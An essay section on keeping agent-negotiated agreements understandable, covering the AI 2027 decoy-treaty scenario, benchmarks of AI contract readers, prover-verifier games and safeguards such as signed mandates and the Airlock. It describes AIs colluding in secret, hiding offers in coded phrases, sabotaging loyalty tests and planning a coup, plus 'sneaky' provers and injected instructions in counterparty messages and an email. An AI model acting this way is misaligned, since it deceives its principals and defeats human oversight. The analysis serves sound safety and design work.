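In the other ending of AI 2027, only the American AI, Safer-4, is loyal. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, secretly contacts Safer-4 and offers to betray China for a share of the resources in space. The two systems write a "decoy" peace treaty for the public, which gives both countries almost everything they want. Consensus-1 will enforce the decoy and, secretly, the real bargain. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Chinese leaders only about the decoy. Two years later, a coup that the AIs had planned removes those leaders from power.

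The scenario doesn't give the wording of either treaty, and nothing in the plot depends on difficult language. The public text could be a single page that anyone can read. Inspectors could confirm that each country had installed the new chips, each government would know that the other had read the same terms, and both could take their time approving them. China's trust would still be unwarranted, because it depends on how Consensus-1 will behave in 2030. Chinese leaders had no way to know that, so they couldn't have understood what they were agreeing to, even if the treaty was plainly written. Registering it under Article 102 wouldn't have told them anything more.

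A 2026 sequel, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, has a similar plot with three AIs. A public arms-control treaty conceals a deal that gives half of space to one disloyal AI, a quarter to another, and a quarter to the United States and its allies. Again, only the White House learns of the deal, because only its AI is honest.

### What the story has to assume

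The most basic assumption in these stories is that the systems have stable, long-term aims that differ from those of the people they work for. AI 2027 describes how training could gradually distort a helpful and honest character until little of it remains. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. The disloyalty Liu measured in current agents, such as revealing a client's limit, looks more like carelessness than an attempt to pursue aims of their own.

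The systems must also be able to bargain in secret. A footnote in AI 2027 suggests that DeepCent-2 could hide its offer in euphemisms and coded phrases in its public writing. Because neither system trusts the other, they also need a way to enforce the deal. In the scenario, the jointly designed successor serves this purpose. AI 2027 says that building one is impossible today but would be easy once someone had worked out how to give such systems the intended aims.

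That makes the secret deal fragile too. If it is hard for humans to build an AI that reliably pursues what they intend, it may be hard for two AIs to build one that honours their bargain. The sequel reflects this difficulty, as its three systems are only "fairly certain" that they have succeeded. An AI that wasn't sure might not hand over control.

The story also assumes that humans can't independently check whether an AI is loyal. American diplomats correctly warn China that its AI is probably disloyal, but Chinese leaders suspect a trick. They run tests that the Americans designed, but DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests. Lie detectors don't help, because China wouldn't trust one built by American AIs, and China's own AIs might rig any they built. An honest agent can therefore inform its own principal but may be unable to convince the other side. This could happen without superhuman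 machines. If the shopkeeper's agent told the landlord that the landlord's own agent was cheating him, the landlord might also take the warning for a bargaining tactic.

Finally, the governments have to be in such a hurry that they accept a solution they can't examine, because they fear a war that their AIs helped to bring about. The writers themselves compare guessing what such systems would do to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and Kokotajlo finds the rapid sequence of upheaval and treaty in the sequel "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". The scenarios are best read as showing that such a treaty could deceive its signatories, but they give little idea of how likely that is. The clause about €40 fees, by contrast, would require only a small bias shared by two agents.

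### Terms that a human inspector can check

The sequel also contains a treaty term that doesn't depend on trusting an AI. Until the new chips are ready, the countries shut down about 90% of the world's computing power for AI and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining processors. A human inspector can see whether a cable has been cut. The measure disrupts the economy badly, so the countries are relieved to replace it with Consensus-1, which costs much less but can't be checked by any human. Keeping a term that people can understand would have cost the countries that difference, and in the story the saving helps persuade governments to accept one they don't understand.

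Kokotajlo's team has since proposed a treaty. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway AI development and spend about a decade making the technology safe. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes what appears to be the same plan, which calls for a "verified slowdown" and an agreement between all major world powers. How much trust such a treaty would deserve depends largely on who verifies compliance. If each government must rely on its own AI to check whether the other is complying, it faces the same problem as the Chinese leaders in the story.

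## Letting an AI read the agreement for you

A government that relies on its own AI to explain a treaty is an extreme case of what many people may soon choose to do. The shopkeeper could give her lease to a second AI, called a reader agent, and ask it whether to sign. If its advice is good enough, she may not need to understand the lease, just as most drivers let a mechanic judge their brakes. This is the most serious alternative to people understanding their agreements themselves. It costs very little, and it could also work for the firm whose agents close 300 deals a day.

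In *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers*, the law professors Arbel and Becher (2022) described such tools before ChatGPT existed and called them "smart readers". Arbel (2022) writes in a summary on his website that they can simplify a contract, tailor the explanation to the person, interpret the terms and compare them with those of other contracts.

Arbel and Becher later tested language models on consumer contracts and privacy policies. *How Smart are Smart Readers?* reports that the models cut the length by 66.9% and the reading time by almost 15 minutes, and turned college-level prose into text a fifth grader could read, without losing much of the essential information. Arbel (2024) concedes that the models sometimes misinterpreted legal terms or left things out, so they can't replace lawyers, but he considers them a real improvement for everyday transactions.

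Savings like these could persuade people to read contracts they now ignore. But they measure changes in the text, not how much readers learned from it. In Google's experiment, simpler wording raised the share of correct answers by only about four percentage points.

If the shopkeeper relies on a reader agent instead of understanding the lease herself, the agent must be accurate and loyal to her. It must also make different mistakes from the agent that negotiated the lease, and know enough about her to pick out what matters to her.

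### Finding the clauses

Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026), in *LegalHalluLens*, gave four models 510 commercial contracts in which experts had marked 41 types of clause. GPT-5.2 missed 11.6% of the clauses and reported a clause in 11.8% of the cases where there was none. Gemini 3 Flash missed only 4.5% but reported a clause in 19.1% of the cases where there was none.

These miss rates matter more when an explanation depends on several clauses. To explain the €1,900 lease, a reader has to find all three of its conditions. If misses are independent, a reader will find all three 69% of the time with GPT-5.2's miss rate and 87% of the time with Gemini's.

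An AI reader also has to report correctly what it finds. When the models found a clause, their account of it didn't match the experts' in 51% to 57% of cases. The rate was around 30% for dates and deadlines, and 65% to 74% for numbers and obligations. The marking was very strict, since one missing exception made an answer wrong, and a single AI judge did all of it without a check by human experts. These results therefore don't show that the models misread half of all clauses in ways that would hurt a client.

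The kinds of error are more informative. In 21% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.2 had added a condition that wasn't in the contract. The open model Qwen3-32B had left out a real condition in 24% of its wrong answers. If a model adds a condition, the shopkeeper might believe that her lease caps her liability when it doesn't. If it leaves one out, she might think she can leave at three months' notice without learning that this applies only in the first year.

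Smaller models, which people can run on their own computers, make cruder mistakes. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) tested a version of Qwen-3.5 with 4 billion parameters on statements that a contract might support, contradict or not mention. The model labeled about 41 of 220 contradicted statements as supported. Such a model could tell a tenant that they may sublet when the lease forbids it.

### Knowing which clauses are dangerous

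An AI can copy every clause of an agreement accurately and still miss what is wrong with one of them. *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) tested this on clauses from the Japanese government's model contracts, whose official commentary explains the risks in each. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models available, covered 47.5% of the points in the commentary, and the open models covered 17% to 27%.

One clause, from a trademark licence, required the licensee to ask before using the mark on similar goods. According to the commentary, this is because under Japanese law anyone can demand a trademark's cancellation if a licensee misuses it. Opus found this risk, but Shin's own, much smaller model missed it and wrote a fluent review about royalties and quality control.

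The score of 47.5% may be less alarming than it looks, because no human lawyer took the test, and a good one might also leave out half of what an official commentary covers. But Opus graded the answers, including its own, so its score may be too high. Opus also scored 97.8% at drafting whole contracts from a list of agreed terms. The two scores measure different things, but they suggest that AI currently lowers the cost of writing contracts more than the cost of reading them well. In Rasmusen's model of contract-reading costs, lowering the cost of writing helps less than lowering the cost of reading.

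In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice planted terms. They had a language model insert flaws into real contracts, such as omissions and contradictions between sections, producing more than 7,500 altered contracts. In one set, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged over 90% of the flawed contracts, but only about half the contracts it flagged had a flaw. Together with its overall accuracy, this implies that it also flagged roughly 95% of the sound ones, so the shopkeeper would learn almost nothing from such a model's warning.

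The models in that study were small and are now old, so current ones may do much better. But the flaws were probably easier to find than a real trap, because nobody had designed them to escape notice and an automatic check discarded any that weren't strong enough. A landlord who wanted to mislead tenants would keep the clauses that this check discarded. Roy Choudhury and colleagues also left the study of flaws that interact with each other to future research.

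Training a model on planted flaws may not help much either. Shin put 26 kinds of one-sided problem into sound clauses and trained a model on reviews of the altered clauses, but the model's score on the official commentary stayed at 24%.

### Following one clause into the next

Under its renewal clause, the €1,900 lease ends after a year unless the rent has risen, but even then it ends if the tenant objects within ten days. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested language models on rules that, like this one, have an exception to an exception, including an invented law on certifying spacecraft. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of 68 spacecraft questions correctly. The researchers then asked it each of the other seven questions ten more times, and it got all 70 answers wrong. Anyone who checked the model by repeating a question would have taken this consistency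 as a sign that its answer was right.

A more detailed prompt reduced those seven errors to four but introduced 20 errors in the opposite direction. By April most of the original errors had disappeared, although the model's name hadn't changed and nobody had announced an update. Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing system, in which fixed logic applies the rules, so they have an interest in finding such errors. Still, their results suggest that last month's test of an AI reader may not apply to the one a client uses today, even if it has improved.

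Insurance contracts offer a closer comparison with leases. Mridul, Kapa and Seneviratne (2026), in *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis*, wrote 58 scenarios and asked three models whether each of ten life-insurance contracts would cover them, refuse them or not apply. That made 580 questions per model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 88% right, ChatGPT-5.3 73% and Gemini 3 65%. (Claude had also drafted the contracts, which may have helped it.)

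Almost half of the 430 errors confused "refused" with "not applicable". A bereaved family receives nothing in either case, so these answers were good enough for them. The worrying errors were the 149 answers, nearly 9% of the total, that wrongly described the contract as giving cover. Other errors came from inferring too much from what a contract left out. In one scenario, a drunk driver dies in a crash. Most of the contracts had no exclusion for alcohol, so the ordinary death benefit was payable, but many answers wrongly treated it as excluded.

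### A second opinion from the same source

A loyal reader agent needs an owner whose income doesn't depend on whether the user signs. If a lettings website offers a free reader and earns a commission on each lease, it makes more money when the reader reassures tenants. Liu's tests showed that agents can fail the people they represent without any such motive, but commercial bias would be harder to spot than carelessness, because a biased reader can mislead without inventing anything, for example by describing the rent at length and the renewal clause briefly.

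Even a loyal reader adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent that negotiated the lease. Suppose 10% of the leases that reach the shopkeeper contain a trap, and her reader catches 90% of traps but raises false alarms on 20% of sound leases. If the reader finds nothing wrong with a lease, the chance that it contains a trap falls to 1.4%. But her negotiating agent has already accepted these leases, so if both agents run on the same model, the remaining traps are the ones that model tends to miss. The reader might then catch only 30% of them, and if it found nothing wrong, the chance of a trap would fall only to 8.9%.

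Yadav and Gurugubelli saw something similar when they made copies of one model challenge and defend each other's answers about contracts. The debate cut invented clauses from 524 to 287, but real clauses with wrong content only fell from 642 to 641. They attribute the second result to the challenger having the same preconceptions as the model it was checking.

Using several different models helps less than expected because they often make the same mistakes. When language models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In the insurance test, all three models gave the same wrong answer to 33 of the 580 questions. If their errors had been independent, all three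 would have been wrong on only about seven. Some of the 33 probably reflect the disputed line between "refused" and "not applicable". *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more similar errors, so second opinions may become less independent as models improve.

A vote also wastes information. For 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, so an answer that only one model gives is sometimes worth checking. The shopkeeper could have two or three models read the lease and look up only the clauses they disagree about. With 15 models, she would probably have to look up most of the lease.

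If the landlord's AI reader makes the same mistake, nobody notices for a while. Both sides might believe that the tenant can leave after 18 months without paying, and act on that belief. The trouble starts when the landlord sells the building to someone who reads the lease correctly.

All these errors occurred on text that nobody had written to fool a machine. Whoever drafts a contract has an interest in how the other side reads it, and may include passages meant to influence an AI reader rather than inform a human. A landlord's agent could also test drafts on the AI readers that tenants commonly use and send one that raises no warning. If both sides use the same model, the agent can test drafts on an exact copy of the tenant's reader. None of these studies of contract reading measured how well AI readers withstand such tactics, but the instructions that Liu embedded in a counterparty's messages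 made negotiating agents breach their duties more often. Error rates from ordinary contracts therefore probably underestimate the errors AI readers would make on contracts with a dishonest author.

### A true summary and a useful one

Suppose the shopkeeper's reader reports that the lease "saves €1,200 a year, rent linked to inflation". That is true for the first year, and a person in a hurry would probably sign. But the summary leaves out that she could owe €72,504 for premises she no longer uses.

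A model could produce this summary without intending to mislead. To shorten a text by two thirds, it has to rank the clauses and drop the less important ones. The three clauses of this lease are harmful only in combination, so a model that ranks them one at a time will cut one or two and describe the rest accurately.

The reader would do better to organise its report by what could happen to her. For this lease, a few lines are enough.

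| After the first year | What the shopkeeper pays | Clauses responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation was 2% or less | Nothing more: the lease ends and she has saved €1,200 | None |
| Inflation was 5%, and she objects within ten days | Nothing more: the lease ends and she has saved €1,200 | None |
| Inflation was 5%, she misses the deadline and stays three years | €72,504 for a shop she uses | Rent increase, renewal |
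| The same, but she leaves halfway through | €72,504, half of it for a shop she no longer uses | All three |
| The same, but she leaves at once (worst case) | €72,504 for a shop she doesn't use | All three |

The table covers only the two levels of inflation in the example, but unlike the summary, it shows her that the outcome depends on a ten-day deadline. She can put the deadline in her calendar or ask the landlord to remove it. She can also check the worst case by reading three short clauses and multiplying €2,014 by 36.

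Mridul and colleagues built their answer key in this form, with an outcome for every scenario and contract and the exact words that justify it. They first had to translate the contracts into a formal model, with AI help and expert review, which would be expensive for one lease. When they asked ordinary language models to supply the supporting words, the quality varied. For contracts to which the scenario didn't apply, some answers cited only "term life insurance" as evidence. So the shopkeeper should read the quoted clause as well as the outcome. If a quotation doesn't support its row, that is a reason to distrust the report.

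The table should have different rows for different people. A chain of shops with a legal department will rarely miss a deadline, but someone who runs a shop alone and fell ill last winter might. An AI given only a tenant's rent limit can't tell which kind of tenant she is, so it should ask her a few questions about her business before it writes the report. She may also want to add her own rows.

### Explanations that a weaker reader can check

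The table's one serious weakness is that the shopkeeper can confirm that a row is right but not that no row is missing. The AI reader needs only one example to show that she could owe €72,504, but to show that she could never owe more, it has to rule out every other combination of events, and she can't repeat that work.

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem for decades. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier questions the prover before deciding whether to accept it. Prover-verifier games, which date from 2021, use this setup to train AI systems. The verifier learns to tell sound arguments from unsound ones, while the prover learns to write arguments that the verifier accepts. If training succeeds, even a much weaker verifier can rely on its own judgment of what the prover writes. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI applied the method to school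 mathematics. They also trained a "sneaky" prover to get wrong answers past the verifier, so the verifier had to learn to reject them.

Training one model to be both correct and easy to check can make it less often correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) calls this loss a "legibility tax" and avoids it by dividing the work. A solver is trained only to get the right answer, and a translator then puts the solution into a form that a verifier can check. In theory, the translator's best strategy is to represent the solver's work faithfully.

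A reader agent could divide its work in the same way, with one model working through the combinations in a lease and another putting the results in a table. It would be harder to train than a model for school mathematics, which has answer keys. Nobody knows for certain what a new lease requires in every case, and a court may decide the question years later.

These methods also depend on the verifier checking correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may misjudge even a prescribed check, and that an honest model may fail to answer a fair question. If the shopkeeper has to verify three steps and gets each right 90% of the time, she gets all three right only about 73% of the time. A dishonest prover can lower that rate further by choosing the steps she is most likely to get wrong.

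Even a careful verifier can't tell whether some arguments are sound. For example, the landlord's agent might send a forty-step argument that the tenant can never owe more than €5,000. Every step looks plausible, and her AI reader suspects an error but can't find it. Researchers who study debates between AI systems call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. If she accepts any argument that nobody can refute, she will sign leases with hidden traps, but if she rejects any argument with a step she can't verify, she will turn down some good leases.

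With the €1,900 lease, she can avoid the dilemma by having a machine try every combination of conditions. That kind of search may be impossible for agreements like the rigged loan products, so a reader agent that declares one of them safe is giving an opinion, however confident it sounds.

### When a reader agent adds understanding

The shopkeeper can find out whether the reader has helped her understand her lease by closing its report and answering the questions from a test of legibility. If she can say what it would cost to leave early and by what date she has to object, the reader has done what a good solicitor does, probably for much less money. But if she can say only that the reader approved the lease, she now depends on two agents instead of one. She may still be safer than before, but she has to judge the reader's reliability without seeing its mistakes.

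The firm with 300 small deals a day can reasonably depend on its AI reader in that way. No single error costs much, and the firm can test the reader by mixing in contracts with known traps and counting how many it catches. It would have to repeat the test regularly, since a model can change without notice. The shopkeeper has only one lease to judge her reader by and could lose her business over it, so it makes sense for her to spend half an hour reading the table and the clauses behind its worst row.

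Arbel and Becher worry that smart readers could lead judges and policymakers to become less vigilant too early. If courts came to treat access to a free smart reader as enough warning, the person who relied on it would bear the consequences of its mistakes.

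## Ways to keep agreements understandable, and what each one prevents

A reader agent's mistakes matter less if the lease can't do much harm. The shopkeeper and the landlord can limit the harm by restricting which terms their agents may agree to, or how the agents may commit them to a lease. Every such restriction takes time or attention, or rules out some good deals.

### Terms that people and agents already know

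Stern and Greenwood propose a shared library of standard terms for deals between agents, modelled on the Creative Commons copyright licences. A photographer who wants others to share her pictures picks one of the six main licences instead of writing her own. Each licence has a full legal text, a short summary in plain words and a tag that software can read. Anyone who has learned what a licence allows doesn't have to read it again when another photograph uses it.

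Agents could cite clauses from a library of lease terms instead of drafting them. *Agent TCP/IP* (2025) describes a design for transactions in which agents can refer to, add or remove standard clauses, and record each draft on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. The shopkeeper could then reliably see where her lease differs from the standard one.

A library would expose the clause buried on page 41, because any clause not in the library would show up as a departure from it. It might not prevent the €1,900 lease, because the danger there comes from combining common clauses. Many landlords use index-linked rents, automatic renewals and charges for leaving early, so a library would probably contain a version of each. A library of 100 optional clauses allows 161,700 different sets of three. Creative Commons keeps the number of combinations small by offering a few finished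 licences, and a lease library could do the same with leases.

But a few standard leases won't suit everyone. If every lease in the library had a fixed rent, the café and its landlord would lose the €350 a month that a seasonal rent could bring them. Whoever writes the library also gains a lot of power. If a landlords' association wrote it, tenants would accept its standard lease without reading it because everyone else had signed it.

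### Limits on what a lease can do

A cap on what the shopkeeper can owe protects her even from clauses she has misread. Suppose the €1,900 lease limits what she owes after leaving to three months' rent, regardless of the other clauses. If inflation reaches 5% and she misses the deadline and then has to leave, she owes €6,042 instead of €72,504. If the chance of this is 5%, her expected cost falls from about €3,625 to about €302, well below the €1,200 she saves in the first year. The lease is now a good deal, and she can see that without working out how the three clauses combine.

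A ceiling that limits damages but not the price, as is common in business contracts, would not cover the €72,504, because on paper that sum is rent. A ceiling also doesn't prevent losses that never appear as a debt, such as the café losing its premises. Small charges below the ceiling can still add up. A firm that closes 300 deals a day with a ceiling of €50 each could still lose €15,000 a day.

The landlord will want something in return. If the shop always stood empty for a year after such a departure, he would lose €24,168 in rent and recover only €6,042. At a 5% chance of departure, that €18,126 shortfall would cost him about €906 on average, so he might ask for another €75 a month in the first year. That would cancel the shopkeeper's advantage over the plain lease. If he can usually find a new tenant within three months, the ceiling costs him nothing.

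A limit on linked conditions, meant to stop clauses from combining in this way, is easy to get around. Suppose a rule bars any condition from depending on another. The €1,900 lease breaks the rule, because it renews only if the rent rises, and the rent rises only if inflation exceeds 2%. The landlord's agent could instead write that the lease renews if inflation exceeds 2%. The lease would then follow the rule, but the shopkeeper would owe the same money in the same cases.

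It would be better to count the uncertain events that affect what she owes, because rewording the clauses doesn't change that number. Here there are three: high inflation, a missed deadline and an early departure. If the rule allowed only two, the landlord could still comply by making the lease renew every time, whatever the inflation. With the rent staying at €1,900, she would face a 20% chance of owing €68,400, an expected cost of €13,680. This lease is worse for her than the original, but she is more likely to notice the problem because she has only four cases to consider instead of eight.

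Counting events also has drawbacks. The café's agents would have to give up the ten extra conditions that were worth €30 a month. Software can also count events only if the agents write their terms in a structured form, because a phrase such as "in good order" can depend on any number of events without naming one.

An expiry date is simpler. If the lease ends after a year unless both principals sign again, the shopkeeper can't be bound by a renewal she forgot to refuse. But if she forgets to renew, she loses the shop. She may also have spent €9,000 fitting it out and need more than a year to earn that back. The landlord can then demand a higher rent, and she may pay it to avoid fitting out another shop. A firm with thousands of agreements would have to deal with dozens of expiry dates a week, and if its agents renewed them all automatically, the dates would no longer protect it.

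### Signed mandates

The shopkeeper can also limit what her agent does. If those limits exist only as text in the agent's instructions, the agent may misread them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts such limits in a signed record that other companies' software checks before a purchase goes through.

In the current version, set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy these particular goods. A Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for them. The seller signs its offer, and the mandates include a hash of that offer, which is a short string calculated from its text. Changing a single letter of the offer produces a different hash, so nobody can substitute another offer later without being noticed.

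A shopper using AP2 can either review and approve the final purchase herself or sign a set of constraints and let the agent complete any purchase that meets them. The specification recommends that this advance permission expire as soon as the task allows. It also forbids using a language model to run the screen where she gives her approval. This rule should make it harder for an agent to ask her to approve an amount that nobody has offered, as some agents did in Liu's tests.

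AP2 covers purchases. If the shopkeeper rented her shop through a similar system, a signed limit of €2,100 a month would still allow the €1,900 lease, and she couldn't easily deny that she had authorised her agent. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready online shops are for agents, points out that signed mandates don't show whether the goods in the cart matched what the person asked for. Mandates also work only where the seller has adopted them.

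Retailers such as Target already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own, according to PYMNTS. A shopper who approved only a budget for a holiday could therefore end up with a non-refundable fare.

A better constraint would limit the shopkeeper's total commitment to €25,000, including every renewal. The plain lease costs €24,000 and would pass. The €1,900 lease would fail because it could cost her as much as €95,304 (€22,800 for the first year and €72,504 afterwards). AP2 lets developers add new kinds of constraint if they also supply a procedure for checking them, so they could add this one. But someone would have to calculate the most the lease could cost, and the shopkeeper would have to think of the constraint before the agent starts. The specification is still changing, so developers may yet add ready-made constraints. According to AP2's website, standardisation will continue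 in working groups at FIDO, an industry alliance best known for login standards.

### A record of the terms

A payment mandate doesn't record the seller's terms. The Legal Context Protocol (LCP), which the American Arbitration Association and the technology company Integra Ledger launched on 24 June 2026, is meant to fill this gap. According to the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, payment systems show what a buyer paid and identity systems show who acted, but neither shows which terms applied or which country's law governs the deal.

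A seller who adopts the Legal Context Protocol puts a small file at a fixed address on its website. According to the protocol's *The Standard*, the file only has to contain a link to the seller's terms, which can be in any file format. The protocol's pre-launch draft also offers four optional levels.

| Level | What the seller provides | What the record can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
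| 1 | A link to the terms | Where the buyer could find them | Whether the text has changed since |
| 2 | A fingerprint of the terms | Which text was on offer | Whether the buyer expressly agreed |
| 3 | A request for a signature | That the buyer's key signed that text | Whether anyone on her side understood it |
| 4 | A dispute procedure and contacts | Where to take a complaint | Whether the terms are fair |

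If the landlord published his lease with a fingerprint, he couldn't alter page 41 afterwards and claim it had always read that way. The shopkeeper's agent could check the text just before signing and keep a copy. The same method would establish the wording of the landlord's house rules on that day, but if the lease lets him amend them, the fingerprint proves only their earlier wording.

Such a record can put a tenant who didn't understand her lease at a disadvantage. The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* acknowledges that it is unclear whether an agent understands terms in any meaningful sense, and says the record "substitutes structural certainty for psychological inquiry". At level 3, a buyer can no longer claim that she never consented, because a signature exists. If the shopkeeper's agent signs the €1,900 lease, the landlord has excellent evidence that she accepted it, even if she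 has never heard of the renewal clause. The appendix says consumer-protection law can still override the terms, but that may not help her because she is renting for a business.

The protocol costs very little to adopt, and a computer can check a fingerprint almost instantly, but adoption is voluntary. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm that may have a financial interest in some of the companies involved, notes that sellers bear the cost now and benefit only if a dispute arises. It also warns that larger commerce protocols could add the same function.

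### When a person has to approve

PYMNTS reported that the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off, while the American Arbitration Association describes it as an audit trail that does not slow or block a deal. Both accounts have a basis in the draft. The halting is part of a buyer's policy, a set of rules that the buyer's own software applies before it signs anything. LCP's *Buyer Policy* is only advisory, so each buyer decides whether to have such rules and what they should be.

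The draft Legal Context Protocol suggests asking a human to approve any commitment above a set amount, any first deal with a new counterparty and any deal involving an unfamiliar jurisdiction. It also lets a more senior agent give the approval instead, in which case no human need see the deal. In a worked example in Appendix A, a company's agent may sign alone only below $10,000. The agent tries to commit to spending $25,000 a year with a supplier, so the software stops it, and a person reads and approves the terms.

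The same example shows why it matters how a buyer measures the amount. The company's policy allows recurring plans of up to $5,000 a month without human approval. Over a year that could come to $60,000, more than twice the commitment that needed approval. Similarly, a shopkeeper who wants to approve any commitment above €30,000 would never see the €1,900-a-month lease if her software counted only the first year's rent of €22,800.

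The shopkeeper's software might have no better figure to use. Under the draft policy, it looks at structured fields such as the price and the jurisdiction and ignores the wording of the terms. This protects it from instructions that a dishonest seller has hidden in the text, but it also means the software misses the three clauses of the lease. The rule about new counterparties would serve her better because it sends her the lease whatever the rent is, though she would still have to understand it.

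A buyer can work out roughly where to set the threshold. Let p be the chance that a deal is bad, d the chance that a reviewer notices, L the loss the reviewer would prevent and c the cost of the review. Reviewing is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c

If 2% of deals are bad, a reviewer catches 60% of the bad ones, and each review takes ten minutes that cost €10, she should review deals that could lose more than about €833. This threshold applies to the possible loss, which for the shop lease is far more than the rent. If she approves everything, d is zero and her review is worthless. Stern and Greenwood similarly question how much human review achieves, because many users barely skim the terms they accept. They still consider it necessary for high-value or complex deals at agents' current stage of development.

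An agent could avoid a €10,000 threshold by splitting a €25,000 commitment into three smaller ones, perhaps without meaning to. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for payments by agents, sets daily, weekly and monthly spending limits, which would catch this if the parts fell within the same period. It requires a biometric check before anyone raises the budget, and it lets the principal freeze her agent's activity in an emergency.

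If a firm makes 300 deals a day and sends 5% of them to a person, at ten minutes each, that takes two and a half hours of the person's time a day. For the shopkeeper, the main drawback is delay. Suppose there is a 3% chance each day that another tenant takes the shop, and the deal is worth €3,600 to her over three years. Thinking about it for two days then costs her about €213 on average, which is little compared with the €72,504 debt it could help her avoid.

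### Time to cancel

A cooling-off period lets the shopkeeper sign at once and change her mind afterwards, so she doesn't risk losing the shop while she reads. EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. That law doesn't cover the shopkeeper because she is renting for her business, so she would have to negotiate such a right.

A two-week cooling-off period is long enough to discover that the agent has rented a shop on the wrong street, or to have a solicitor read the lease. It doesn't help with effects that appear later, unless someone finds them by reading the lease. The €1,900 lease causes no trouble until its second year. The landlord and the shopkeeper could agree on a second cooling-off period, starting when he tells her in writing that the lease has renewed and what she would owe if she left. That would protect her from a missed deadline.

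The landlord bears most of the cost. If he keeps the shop empty for 14 days and she cancels, he loses about €875 in rent. Agents could make this much more common. A tenant's agent could sign five leases in an afternoon, then let her keep one and cancel the rest. The other four landlords could lose up to €3,500 in total. Landlords would probably respond by charging for cancellation, which would also discourage tenants who honestly misunderstood what they signed from cancelling.

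### When the text and the code disagree

If software collects the rent, the shopkeeper also needs to know that the software follows the lease she read. Ian Grigg, who worked on systems for trading financial assets online, devised a format for this in the mid-1990s called the Ricardian contract. It is a single document that a person can read as a contract and a program can read as data. The issuer signs it, and every later transaction carries its fingerprint, so people and software refer to the same document.

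This prevents the landlord from showing the shopkeeper one document and giving the rent software another. It doesn't guarantee that the wording and the data in that document mean the same thing. Suppose the software raises the rent by twice the whole inflation rate, instead of twice the part above 2%. At 5% inflation, it charges €2,090 a month instead of €2,014. Over three years, that adds up to €2,736.

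The lease therefore has to say whether the wording or the code controls when the two disagree. The shopkeeper can reclaim the €2,736 if the wording controls, but she owes it if the code does, even though she read every word correctly. People who don't read code can understand what they have agreed to only if the wording controls. The drawback is that a person or a court may have to interpret the wording, and the software may already have paid the money to someone who won't return it.

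The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2016 it raised about 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million. Under its terms, the code prevailed over any description of it. The code paid departing investors before it reduced their recorded balances. On 17 June an attacker exploited this with a program that triggered another payment as soon as the last one arrived. With a balance of 10 ether, for example, the attacker could withdraw 10 ether repeatedly. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, worth some $50 million, into an account under their control.

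Under The DAO's own terms, this was arguably a permitted withdrawal. In July, most of the people running Ethereum changed the blockchain's rules so that investors could get their money back, while a minority continued with the old version. The investors had agreed to be bound by the code, but few of them had known what it allowed.

The flaw in The DAO seems to have been an accident, but other programmers have planted misleading code on purpose. *The Art of the Scam* (Torres, Steichen and State, 2019) studies "honeypots", Ethereum programs that appear to contain a mistake from which someone reading the code could profit. One type appears to pay out its entire balance, and refund the deposit, to anyone who sends at least as much as it holds. If it holds 1 ether, a reader might send 2 and expect to receive 3. But Ethereum adds the deposit to the balance before the program compares the two amounts,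 so the program compares 2 with 3 and keeps the money. The same happens with a deposit of any size, unless the balance was zero beforehand.

Torres and colleagues searched more than two million programs and identified 690 honeypots, although a manual check suggested that about 13% of their tool's reports were wrong. They found 240 victims and more than $90,000 in profits for the creators. The sums are small, and the victims were trying to take someone else's money, but they could read code and had the complete text, and they still misunderstood it. Another type of honeypot used a long row of blank spaces to push a line of code off the edge of the screen. Its creators relied on readers not scrolling that far, much as a landlord might rely on a tenant not reaching page 41.

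### Contracts that carry proofs

A ceiling in a lease limits what the parties may owe, but an agent can still make a commitment that exceeds it. In the design by Ciliberto and colleagues, the agent must prove that an action complies with the contract before taking it. Their example is a travel contract that sets a budget of €2,000 and allows a family's passport to go only to the consulate. The travel agency's agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. The agent can affect the outside world only through requests to the Airlock.

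Let C(s) mean that a situation s complies with the contract, and let D(s, s′) mean that the requested action could lead from s to s′. The agent has to prove that

C(s) and D(s, s′) imply C(s′)

for every s that fits what the agent can see, and for every s′, including any that occurs while the action is still under way. It must also prove that D allows at least one s′. Without this requirement, an action that the model didn't cover would pass, because a claim about every outcome is trivially true if there are no outcomes.

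For example, suppose the agency has already committed €900 of the budget and wants to book a hotel for €1,050, with a possible fee of up to €60. The total could reach €2,010, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the booking. If the hotel costs €1,000 instead, the total can't exceed €1,960, so the agent can prove that the booking is safe. The Airlock only has to check the proof, which is easy even if finding one is difficult.

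In the design's worked example, the agent tries to book an unrated hotel because the hotel pays the agency a commission. Later, a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to a stranger, and the agent also tries to collect its fee before the visa comes through. The Airlock rejects all three requests because the agent can't prove that they comply with the contract.

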